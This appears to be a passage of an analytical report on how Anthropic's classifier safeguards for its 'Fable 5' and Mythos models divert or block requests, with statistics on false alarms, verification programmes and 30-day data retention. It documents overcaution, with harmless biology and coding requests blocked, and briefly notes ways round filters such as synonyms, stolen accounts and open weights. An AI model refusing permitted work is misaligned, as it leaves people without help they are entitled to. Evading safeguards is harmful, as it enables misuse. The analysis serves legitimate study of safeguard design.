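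That advantage may not last long. In Firefox trials without safeguards, Opus 5 was writing working exploits 52.4% of the time by September, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic puts cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5, but it can't control what other developers release. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested already completed about 60% of the risky tasks the team could check.

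A separate classifier offers little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model on their own computers can leave the classifier out. A developer could instead exclude cyberattack material from the training data. A jailbreak can't retrieve knowledge that a model never learned, although someone with the weights could train it on the missing material. Excluding the material would also make the model less useful to defenders.

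If open-weight models catch up with Fable, its safeguards will mainly have delayed misuse. The delay could still be valuable, because Anthropic's partners can use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them. How much it helps depends on how quickly software makers fix the flaws and users install the updates.

### Real attacks prevented

The number of attacks that the safeguards prevent depends on three quantities. Let *A* be the number of attacks that people would carry out with Fable if it had no safeguards, *d* the share that the safeguards stop, and *s* the share of those stopped attackers who succeed by other means. Then:

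attacks prevented = *A* × *d* × (1 − *s*)

Robustness tests give a rough idea of *d*, but not of how many blocked attackers would succeed with another model. Suppose 100 people would attack with an unprotected Fable and the safeguards stop 95 of them, in line with the result for Anthropic's automated attacker. If a tenth of those 95 succeed with another model, the safeguards prevent about 86 attacks. If nine tenths do, the safeguards prevent about 10. Raising *d* from 95% to 99% would prevent about four more attacks in the first case and fewer than one in the second. Once a classifier is this strong, the availability of other models can matter more than further improvements to it.

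No public data give *A* or *s*. A count of flags would not help much, because most flagged users are probably harmless, and people who expected a block and never tried leave no record. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It could investigate a sample of flagged conversations and publish the share that appeared malicious, which would give outsiders a first estimate of how many attackers the safeguards stop.

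It would be much harder to find out what those attackers did next. After the July attack on Hugging Face, even the company did not know which model the attacker had used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial provider's safeguards had blocked the attacker first.

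## How providers narrow the safeguards and exempt verified users

To reduce false alarms without letting much more misuse through, a provider can train a classifier that separates harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or find out more about who is asking. Anthropic did both between August and November 2026. It also loosened some of its rules, which reduces flags by allowing work it used to restrict.

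Anthropic planned from the start to narrow the safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios at Fable 5's launch that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less common.

### Retraining the biology classifier

For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

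People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now usually get an answer from Fable, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. On 27 August, while offering researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, Anthropic told those in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to its Opus models.

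Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August claim is stronger because it implies that the new classifier lets through at least 85% of the biology content that the launch classifier flagged. If only the September claim is right, total biology fallbacks could have fallen by much less.

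Raising the threshold would also have reduced the flags, but the classifier would have missed more dangerous questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the launch classifier flagged 90% of harmless biology questions and 99.9% of dangerous ones. If Anthropic had cut flags on harmless questions by 85%, to 13.5%, by raising the threshold alone, the signal detection formulas imply that the classifier would have caught only about 76% of dangerous questions. To keep catching 99.9%, it would have needed a separation of about 4.2 standard deviations between its scores for harmless and dangerous questions, instead of 1.8.

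Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. This is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues found that training on permitted topics made their classifier better at detecting attacks. But Anthropic published no miss rate for either version, and "generally trigger" could describe a catch rate of 99.9% or well below that. Outsiders would learn much more if Anthropic tested both versions on the same set of dangerous requests, including jailbreaks, and published the results.

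### Allowing searches for vulnerabilities

Anthropic made Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers more precise and started allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It said the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because it now allowed these searches. It also told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities still lead to a fallback.

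Anthropic didn't say how much of the 60% came from each change. This matters because attackers can get more help under looser rules without the measured miss rate going up. If a criminal asks Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in someone else's source code and it does, that no longer counts as a miss. A fair comparison would score the old and new classifiers against both sets of rules.

The new rule is probably easier for a classifier to apply than the July one, because it depends on whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program, while the July rule depended on how hard an unknown flaw would be to find. Having the source code is some evidence of a legitimate purpose, because companies usually have the code for their own products and outsiders often have only the compiled version. It is much weaker evidence for open-source software, since anyone can download the code.

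Anthropic measured the 60% cut against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which it had tightened when the model returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If the July classifier had doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut would leave them at 80% of the June level. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, so the update more than reversed the July increase, but it didn't say by how much. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

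The evidence on misses is better for cybersecurity than for biology. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. In the Gray Swan coding test, a fallback model handled 95% of requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 99% for Fable 5, according to paddo. The narrower safeguards therefore still flagged nearly everything in a test full of hostile material. However, the test involves attacks on the user rather than users asking for help with an attack, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse.

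Fable 5.2 continued the trend in November, blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The September and November reductions can't be reliably combined, because the September figure counts interventions per Claude Code session and the November figure counts blocked requests in tests.

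### Why it helps to know who is asking

Even a very accurate classifier can't tell from the text whether some requests are meant for defense or attack. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security writer who was studying a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that targeted Claude Code. The writer asked Claude which files the worm searched and where it sent the stolen credentials. Claude's safeguards blocked the question and linked to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A defender needs those details to stop the worm, but someone building a similar one could use them too.

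Verification gives the provider evidence that isn't in the request. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people want help writing an exploit and 100 of them are malicious. All 100,000 apply for verification, and 90% of the honest users and 5% of the malicious ones pass.

| | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 89,910 | 9,990 |
| Malicious users | 5 | 95 |
| Chance that a user is malicious | About 1 in 18,000 | About 1 in 106 |

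Suppose also that a missed attack does 5,000 times as much damage as a false alarm, so a provider should flag anyone whose chance of being malicious is above about 1 in 5,000. Without verification, the provider should flag everyone, because each user's chance is 1 in 1,000. With verification, it can let through those who passed, which cuts false alarms by 90% but also gives five malicious users help.

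Honest people who fail the check are left in a group where malicious users are about nine times as common as before, which gives the provider a reason to treat them more strictly. The effect is weaker in practice because many honest users never apply. But as a verification programme gets better at admitting legitimate professionals, the ones it misses look more suspicious.

### Programmes for security professionals

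OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It verifies individuals and company teams, and has an invitation-only programme for researchers who need even more capable or permissive models. Users with trusted access must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and they may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. It argued that many companies would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, so defenders should get good tools early.

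Anthropic ran two programmes at first, Project Glasswing for Mythos and the Cyber Verification Program for some Opus and Sonnet models. In September, Anthropic told the company Fintable in an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the account's safeguards to allow the uses described in the application.

In October, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, the company added Mythos to the programme and introduced three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the current rules:

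| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
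| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

The checks become stricter with each level. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, describe their security work and state that they have certain protections.

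For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs outside evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without that evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent client work. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

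Approval applies only to an organisation's internal work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. With that separate approval, a security firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf, provided the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm can then help a hospital that has no verified staff, while Anthropic deals with one accountable organisation. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

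Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes, takes the same approach. Anthropic runs it on Mythos 5.1, and paddo points out that customers get the less restricted model's findings but can't write its prompts.

Safeguards can still block verified users. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. It also warns that the classifiers may wrongly block approved work. In a September online discussion quoted by paddo, one person who said they belonged to the programme complained that Fable was still unusable for building systems to detect attacks. Defense Access has explicitly covered that work since October on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but not on Fable.

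### Access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does the same job for biology. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. It had enrolled the first participants by 27 August, 11 weeks after the launch. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology safeguards for participants, but it now describes their safeguards as more permissive.

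The programme is for organisations doing their own research and development. Anthropic set it up with the US government. In September the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations, but said it was working with the government to admit more, including some abroad. It had expanded the programme by November.

Biologists had more to gain from verification than most security staff did. A drug designer who wants Fable's full ability has no real alternative to a trusted access programme, but a programmer who only wants to check source code for flaws no longer needs to join one.

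### Trust signals, feedback and appeals

Providers can also learn about users without asking them to apply. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says that the company is considering "a range of account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards, but doesn't list them. A long record of ordinary use would be an obvious candidate. OpenAI already treats accounts differently after repeated flags.

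Trust signals save honest users the paperwork, but users can't easily challenge a judgement they don't know about. A professional with a new account has little history. An attacker could build a harmless record first or buy an established account. Publishing the exact signals would help honest users correct mistakes but would also show attackers what to imitate.

Users can report a wrong flag through a "Send feedback" option, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. This helps future users more than the person who files the report, because Anthropic doesn't promise to review the request and let the original model answer it. Anthropic also can't assume every report is correct, because the user may be mistaken or trying to weaken the safeguard.

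Applicants whom Anthropic rejects from the Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days and keep any lower level of access they have received. Anthropic advises them to return with stronger evidence, which helps someone who forgot to attach a certificate but not someone who doesn't fit the program's categories.

### Who is left out

Independent penetration testers are the clearest example, because Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing or developing exploits. A tester who works alone can't qualify as a small firm either, since Anthropic requires a firm to have two certified testers or other evidence, such as a recent vulnerability credit in its own name. Team subscriptions also qualify only for Defense Access, so a small company may have to change its plan as well as gather evidence.

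Anthropic's Defense Access is a reasonable option for many independent researchers. It is open to bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers, it covers confirming vulnerabilities, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Individuals could join OpenAI's programme too. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and then applying for Anthropic's, which Liu considers similar. These routes do little for a legitimate tester whose job is to break into a client's network.

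Restrictions by country have less to do with how trustworthy a person is. A Brazilian hospital's security team needs help as much as an American one, but in September it could not have got Mythos 5.1, however skilled or honest it was. Anthropic had some reason to move slowly, because in June the US government had barred all foreign nationals from the previous versions.

The October rules for cybersecurity look more open. They don't require applicants to be based in the United States, and Anthropic accepts passports, national identity cards and CHECK, a British accreditation for penetration testers. Foreign applicants may still find it harder to get Specialized Access because the US government takes part in the reviews.

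The requirements also favour organisations that already have formal security programmes. A company with a current security certificate, managed laptops and a compliance department can apply quickly. A small charity may have none of these, though it is probably less able to defend itself without help. Approved security firms can provide some of that help, if the charity can afford one.

### Stolen and misused accounts

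A verified account is more valuable to steal because the thief gets both the looser safeguards and the owner's good reputation. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by requiring multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and by requiring organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key works like a password for software, so an attacker who steals one could use it for up to a week. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require authentication that resists fake login pages and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

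Red Team Access already has tougher conditions, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on which outside systems those devices can contact. Anthropic relies on organisations to attest to many of these controls and enforces others through its software. In its developer console, for example, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements, and every workspace loses access if the organisation exceeds its user limit.

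These measures can't stop a trusted employee from turning to crime. A verified tester with permission to attack one network could use the model to attack another without permission. But the tester is easier to identify than an anonymous user, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The limits on users also reduce the number of people Anthropic has to trust. These measures work better if Anthropic can review an account's past activity, which is one reason it keeps data.

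### Keeping conversations for 30 days

Since Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's standard policy has been to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic says this helps it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. If it deleted conversations immediately, it might know that a classifier had flagged one but be unable to check whether the flag was right.

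That is a good argument for keeping flagged conversations. The argument for keeping the rest depends more on missed attacks, because Anthropic can't tell in advance which harmless-looking requests will turn out to be part of an attack. Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks or false alarms it found by keeping conversations, and it didn't mention retained conversations when it explained the August biology update.

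The policy affects businesses that handle confidential material. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps some data beyond the 30 days, and that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order about sharing new AI models with the government before release. It concludes that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent concepts. The matching period is weak evidence that officials will see customers' data, because the order concerns access to models rather than conversations. But governments can demand stored conversations, and hackers can steal them.

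Anthropic responded to the privacy concerns in June by promising to log every time an employee looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. But a bank or hospital may have rules against letting a supplier keep the data at all.

An earlier application form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic stores none of their conversations. Anthropic now lets organisations with an exemption take part for their internal work, but everyone else in the programme must accept data retention.

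Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Each customer stores its conversations in cloud systems it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, so Anthropic has accepted that it will temporarily lack some of the records it called for in June.

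The new arrangement should work well against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, because the company and Anthropic both want to stop the misuse. It offers less protection if the company itself is the attacker, because its own employees would review the suspicious conversations.

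## What the share of affected sessions counts and what it justifies

Anthropic wrote in its launch-day post that Fable's safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This is the best-known figure for how often the safeguards interrupt people. Later in the post, Anthropic said its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

The two statements differ slightly because a flag doesn't always lead to a fallback. According to Anthropic's help page, the safeguards block some requests without passing them to another model. A developer who hasn't set up a fallback also gets no answer when a request is flagged. If Anthropic counted only fallbacks, it left out these sessions, in which the user got the least help.

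Anthropic published the figure the day it released the model to the public, so the data presumably came from testers and customers with early access. Those it named in the post included the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose staff have little reason to ask about viruses. The public may have asked about restricted subjects more often than these early users did. Anthropic also didn't define "session" in the post.

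The figure counts both correct flags and false alarms. If the safeguards flagged under 5% of sessions, false alarms affected under 5% too. Most flagged sessions were probably harmless, because misuse is rare, but Anthropic didn't report how many were.

### From requests to sessions

Suppose a classifier flags a share *f* of requests, and each request's chance of a flag is independent of the others. A session with *n* requests avoids every flag with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

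share of sessions affected = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Requests in a session | Sessions affected if *f* = 0.1% | Sessions affected if *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 63.3% |

If 0.5% of requests are flagged, about 5% of 10-request sessions contain a flag, compared with 63% of 200-request sessions. Few people type 200 messages in one chat, but a coding agent can easily make that many requests on one job because it sends a new one after each tool result.

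The same 5% of sessions can therefore correspond to very different rates of flagged requests. If every session had one request, the classifier would flag 5% of requests. With 10 requests per session it would flag about 0.5%, and with 200 about 0.03%.

The share of affected sessions can also be low overall but high among long sessions. Suppose 80% of sessions have 10 requests, 20% have 200, and the classifier flags 0.1% of requests. About 4.4% of all sessions contain a flag, so the provider could truthfully report "under 5%", but 18% of the long sessions contain one.

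This matters for Fable because, according to Anthropic's launch post, its lead over Anthropic's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. The sessions in which people gain most from Fable are therefore also the most likely to contain a flag. However, one flag in a long session may have little effect. In the ProgramBench test, most attempts involved a fallback model, but it completed very few of the steps.

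Two much smaller percentages are easy to confuse with the launch figure, but neither is a fallback rate for Fable. The 0.03% of traffic that Fortune (2026) reported covered only the hidden restriction, and the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues reported came from a trial on an older model. A share of traffic also can't be compared directly with a share of sessions. If a safeguard had a 0.03% chance of flagging each request, independently of the others, it would affect about 6% of 200-request sessions.

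### Why flags come in clusters

Real flags are not independent, because flagged text stays in the conversation and can cause another flag, as Bricken and colleagues warn.

When flags cluster within sessions, the same number of flags affects fewer sessions than the formula predicts. If 0.5% of requests were flagged and the flags came in groups of five within a session, a new group would start at only about 0.1% of requests. About 18% of 200-request sessions would then contain a flag, rather than 63%, though each affected session would lose more of Fable's help.

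When a session uses subagents, the count of affected sessions can overstate the effect on the user. If one of 20 subagents moves to an Opus model and the others stay on Fable, the session counts as affected, just as it would if Opus had written every answer after the first message.

Flags also cluster across sessions. The trade-press article *False Positives* describes developers' reports that words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in project files could cause a block or a fallback. In one documented case, the system switched to Opus when a developer asked it to look for unused lines of code. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to be hit particularly hard. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, so a programmer may be unable to remove it. If the word does cause flags, each new session on a project that uses it could be flagged.

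The share of Fable sessions with a flag can also fall because users take flagged work elsewhere, even if the classifier hasn't improved. Someone who gets a flag every morning may start using Opus for that work or switch to another company's model.

### How an average hides concentration

If 4% of sessions concern biology and all of them fall back, along with 1% of the remaining sessions, the share of affected sessions is 4% + (96% × 1%), or 4.96%. A provider could report the same figure if every kind of session had a 4.96% chance of a fallback.

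In the concentrated case, someone who uses the model only for biology has a fallback in every session, and everyone else has a fallback in one session out of 100. Biology accounts for 81% of the affected sessions. The overall share is correct, but it differs from the rate that either group experiences.

Fable's launch probably resembled the concentrated case, because Anthropic has said that it blocked almost all biology queries at first. If nearly every session with a biology question fell back, and under 5% of all sessions did, then sessions with biology questions can't have made up much more than 5% of the early data. The proportion could have been higher among the public, where students ask about homework and patients ask about test results.

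Anthropic estimated that the traffic affected by the hidden restriction would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A similar figure for the visible fallbacks would be more useful than the share of affected sessions, because it would show whether many customers encountered them occasionally or a few encountered them constantly.

### How the share has changed since June

Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since June, so the launch figure no longer describes the current system. The later announcements mostly give relative changes in one subject, and they use different units.

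| Month in 2026 | Reported change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| July | More false alarms, with no percentage | Harmless requests in routine coding and debugging |
| August | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
| September | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November | 55% fewer | Requests blocked in early tests of Fable 5.2 |

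The effect of the August change on the total depends on how many fallbacks biology had been causing. If fallbacks in other subjects stayed the same, then:

overall reduction = 85% × biology's earlier share of fallbacks

If each affected session counts as one fallback, the total in the example with 4% biology sessions would fall from 4.96% to about 1.6%, a reduction of 69%. If biology had caused only a fifth of fallbacks, the total would fall by 17%. Conversely, if the total had fallen by two thirds, biology would have caused about 78% of fallbacks before the update.

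Anthropic's September figure is an average number of interventions per session, so it doesn't measure how much the share of affected sessions fell. A session that goes from ten interventions to four has 60% fewer, but it is still affected. Even if flags were independent, cutting the share of requests flagged from 0.5% to 0.2%, also a 60% reduction, would lower the share of affected 200-request sessions from 63% to 33%, a fall of about 48%.

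The September reduction is also relative to the stricter July safeguards, so reducing the cybersecurity part of the June share by 60% would give the wrong answer. The overall share has probably fallen since launch, because Anthropic reports fewer false alarms in both biology and cybersecurity, but these figures don't show the current share.

### The argument that most users are unaffected

Anthropic presented the 5% figure as reassurance that the safeguards would rarely get in the way. The figure can't show whether that is true for most people, because it is a share of sessions and each person has many. If each session independently had a 5% chance of containing a flag, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one flagged session. Most people with that many sessions would run into the safeguards in a typical month, though only occasionally.

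If the flags fall mainly on a few people, most users are unaffected, but those few may be unable to use Fable for their work. The evidence about biologists and security staff suggests this is closer to what happened.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, accepted that the hidden restriction would affect a small percentage of users. But he noted that they include people outside the few leading laboratories who study and spread AI, and he considers their work crucial to keeping the technology safe. He objected less to the visible biology and cybersecurity filters, which he called frustrating but within Anthropic's power and intellectually consistent.

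His point about who is affected applies to those filters too. A share of sessions counts a vaccine researcher's experiment the same as a request for a birthday poem. The few users affected could account for much of the good that a more capable model might do.

A small share of affected sessions is a good reason to release a model with safeguards instead of withholding it from everyone, but it does little to justify where the safeguards set the boundary for diverting a session. A system that diverted 5% of sessions at random would affect the same share and prevent almost no misuse.

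### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Anthropic also argues that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal from Fable. This is usually right in the Claude apps, but in other companies' products, users benefit only if the developer has set up a fallback.

Comparing the fallback with a refusal also favours the provider, because the user selected Fable for its answer and Anthropic chose to withhold it. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without downgrading itself. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as mad cow disease. Opus can presumably explain them well, but the switch probably prevented no harm, because any encyclopedia explains them too.

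A good fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, though still not useful, and this can justify a lower threshold, as the cut-off formula shows. The fallback may also reduce the pressure to fix the classifier, because people who get a reasonable answer are less likely to complain or leave than people who get none.

### An earlier release

Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. The dates fit that estimate, since Anthropic released the narrower classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. The suspension took up 19 of those days. If the work had taken equally long without a launch, releasing Fable early gave users about 40 extra days with it. The work might even have taken longer, because Anthropic would have had no public use to learn from.

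The early release also left biologists no worse off than a delay would have. They would have used an Opus model for biology either way, and they got Fable for everything else. This is the most convincing argument for the launch safeguards, provided Anthropic was clear about the restriction before people paid.

But Anthropic was partly responsible for the length of the delay. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. If it had done so earlier, it might have had a more precise classifier in June. Lambert estimated that more than two months had already passed between the end of the model's training and its public release, although he based this on the rollout of the first Mythos model and called it an imperfect measure.

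Some false alarms also took far less than weeks to fix, such as the one Understanding AI reported on "What is protein?" One question is weak evidence, but it suggests Anthropic could have prevented false alarms on at least some elementary questions before launch without a long delay.

The argument also weakens with time. It can justify a rough classifier in June, but not the same false alarms six months later. Anthropic can make the same argument again whenever it releases a more capable model, so users could face a series of temporary restrictions with little time between them.

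### Catastrophic harm against inconvenience

Anthropic's strongest reason for caution is the damage a biological weapon could do. The June system card has some evidence that the model can help with advanced research. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered fungus that attacks crops. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

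Six teams is a small sample, and the task was defensive. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, but said this conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and improve its chances.

There is also evidence that such teams exist. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic does not know how many would try to use Fable.

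This evidence supports restricting advanced virology, but it gives little support for blocking questions about lab results or school biology, which would not help an expert team. Those questions were blocked because the launch classifier could not reliably distinguish them from dangerous ones, including ones an attacker had disguised. Once a better classifier can tell them apart, the size of the possible catastrophe no longer justifies blocking them.

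The groups best able to build a weapon may also be able to bypass the classifiers. According to the system card, a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, could have a significant chance of getting the model's unrestricted biology skills. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritising this, but the possibility still lowers the benefit of wide restrictions on ordinary users.

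The argument is even weaker for some cybersecurity work. Anthropic says it does not find low-risk dual-use requests highly concerning, but its safety margin blocked a large fraction of them on Fable 5. To judge whether blocking them was worthwhile, outsiders would need to know how many riskier requests the margin catches.

Anthropic has sometimes treated breadth as a sign of strength. In its June statement about the suspension, it described the safeguards as "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Complaints are evidence that a filter blocks harmless work, but the same filter can still let attacks through. For example, a filter that blocked every message containing the word "cell" would block harmless questions from biologists, but an attacker could get past it with a synonym. The tests by people trying to break the safeguards are much better evidence of strength.

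### Temporary strictness

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards' initial settings "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic promised to reduce false alarms and has since reported doing so in biology and cybersecurity.

However, the restrictions have not always changed in the same direction. Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier in July, then chose a wider safety margin for the more capable Fable 5.1. If each new model is more capable, the reasons for caution can grow as fast as the classifiers improve.

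The strict safeguards have most clearly been temporary for everyday questions about health and biology. For professional virology or exploit development, Anthropic has mainly offered access through verification instead of loosening Fable's safeguards. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic still said that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allowed it to offer the model to everyone. People who do this work but can't qualify for Mythos have no date for when the safeguards will loosen.

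In June, Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos. By November, organisations could apply through both verification programmes, so Anthropic had made progress on its promise of wider access. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is late in meeting its other aim at launch, to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible". A promise about false alarms would be more useful if it included a number and a date. For example, a provider could commit to flagging under 1% of a fixed set of harmless medical questions by the end of March.

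### What outsiders would need to know

Anthropic publishes more about its rules than about their effects. It has listed in detail the cybersecurity work that it wants Fable 5 to allow or block, which lets a user argue that a particular flag was wrong. Outsiders would need several other kinds of information to judge whether the overall share of affected sessions is reasonable.

| Information needed | Why it matters | What Anthropic has published |
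|---|---|---|
| Definition of a session, with the dates and products covered | Longer sessions contain more flags | "Early data" from June, without a definition |
| Shares of requests and users, as well as sessions | The three can differ greatly | A share of sessions |
| Rates by subject and type of work | An average hides the worst-affected groups | Relative reductions for biology and cybersecurity |
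| How flags are spread among users | A few people may get most of them | An estimate for the hidden restriction only |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | The launch figure combines both kinds | A relative reduction in false positives for cybersecurity |
| Missed misuse before and after each change | Fewer flags may mean weaker protection | Jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, but no miss rates for the biology update |
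| Share of flags that end without an answer | Blocks cost users more than fallbacks | The rules for when this happens |

Much of this would be fairly easy to collect. Anthropic already keeps most Fable conversations for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. If experts reviewed a random sample of 1,000 flagged sessions, they could estimate the share that were false alarms to within about three percentage points, leaving aside their own mistakes and disagreements. Estimating the share for each subject with the same precision would take a sample of similar size from that subject.

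The most informative addition to the launch figure would be the distribution of fallbacks among users. Anthropic could report, for instance, what share of regular users had a fallback in more than a quarter of their sessions last month, and what kind of work they were doing. That would test the argument that most users are unaffected.

Publishing these figures would carry some risk, since an attacker might learn which subjects have the loosest safeguards. But an attacker would learn far less from broad monthly averages than from the notices they already get after each flag. Miss rates are more sensitive, so Anthropic could give those to an independent evaluator, who could publish whether protection had improved or worsened without releasing the test questions.

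Customers can calculate some of the missing figures themselves. The programming interface records which model wrote each answer, so a company can work out its own fallback rate by request, session and employee before deciding whether Fable is worth the price. Several hospitals or software firms could pool their results to produce a figure for their field, but they would still have to review the flagged requests to count the false alarms.

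Independent testing is harder. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators would not run their private test questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days. Even if they had, their benchmarks would only measure fallbacks on chosen tasks, and only the provider can see how often fallbacks happen in ordinary use. OpenAI has disclosed even less than Anthropic, giving no percentage for its Codex rerouting.
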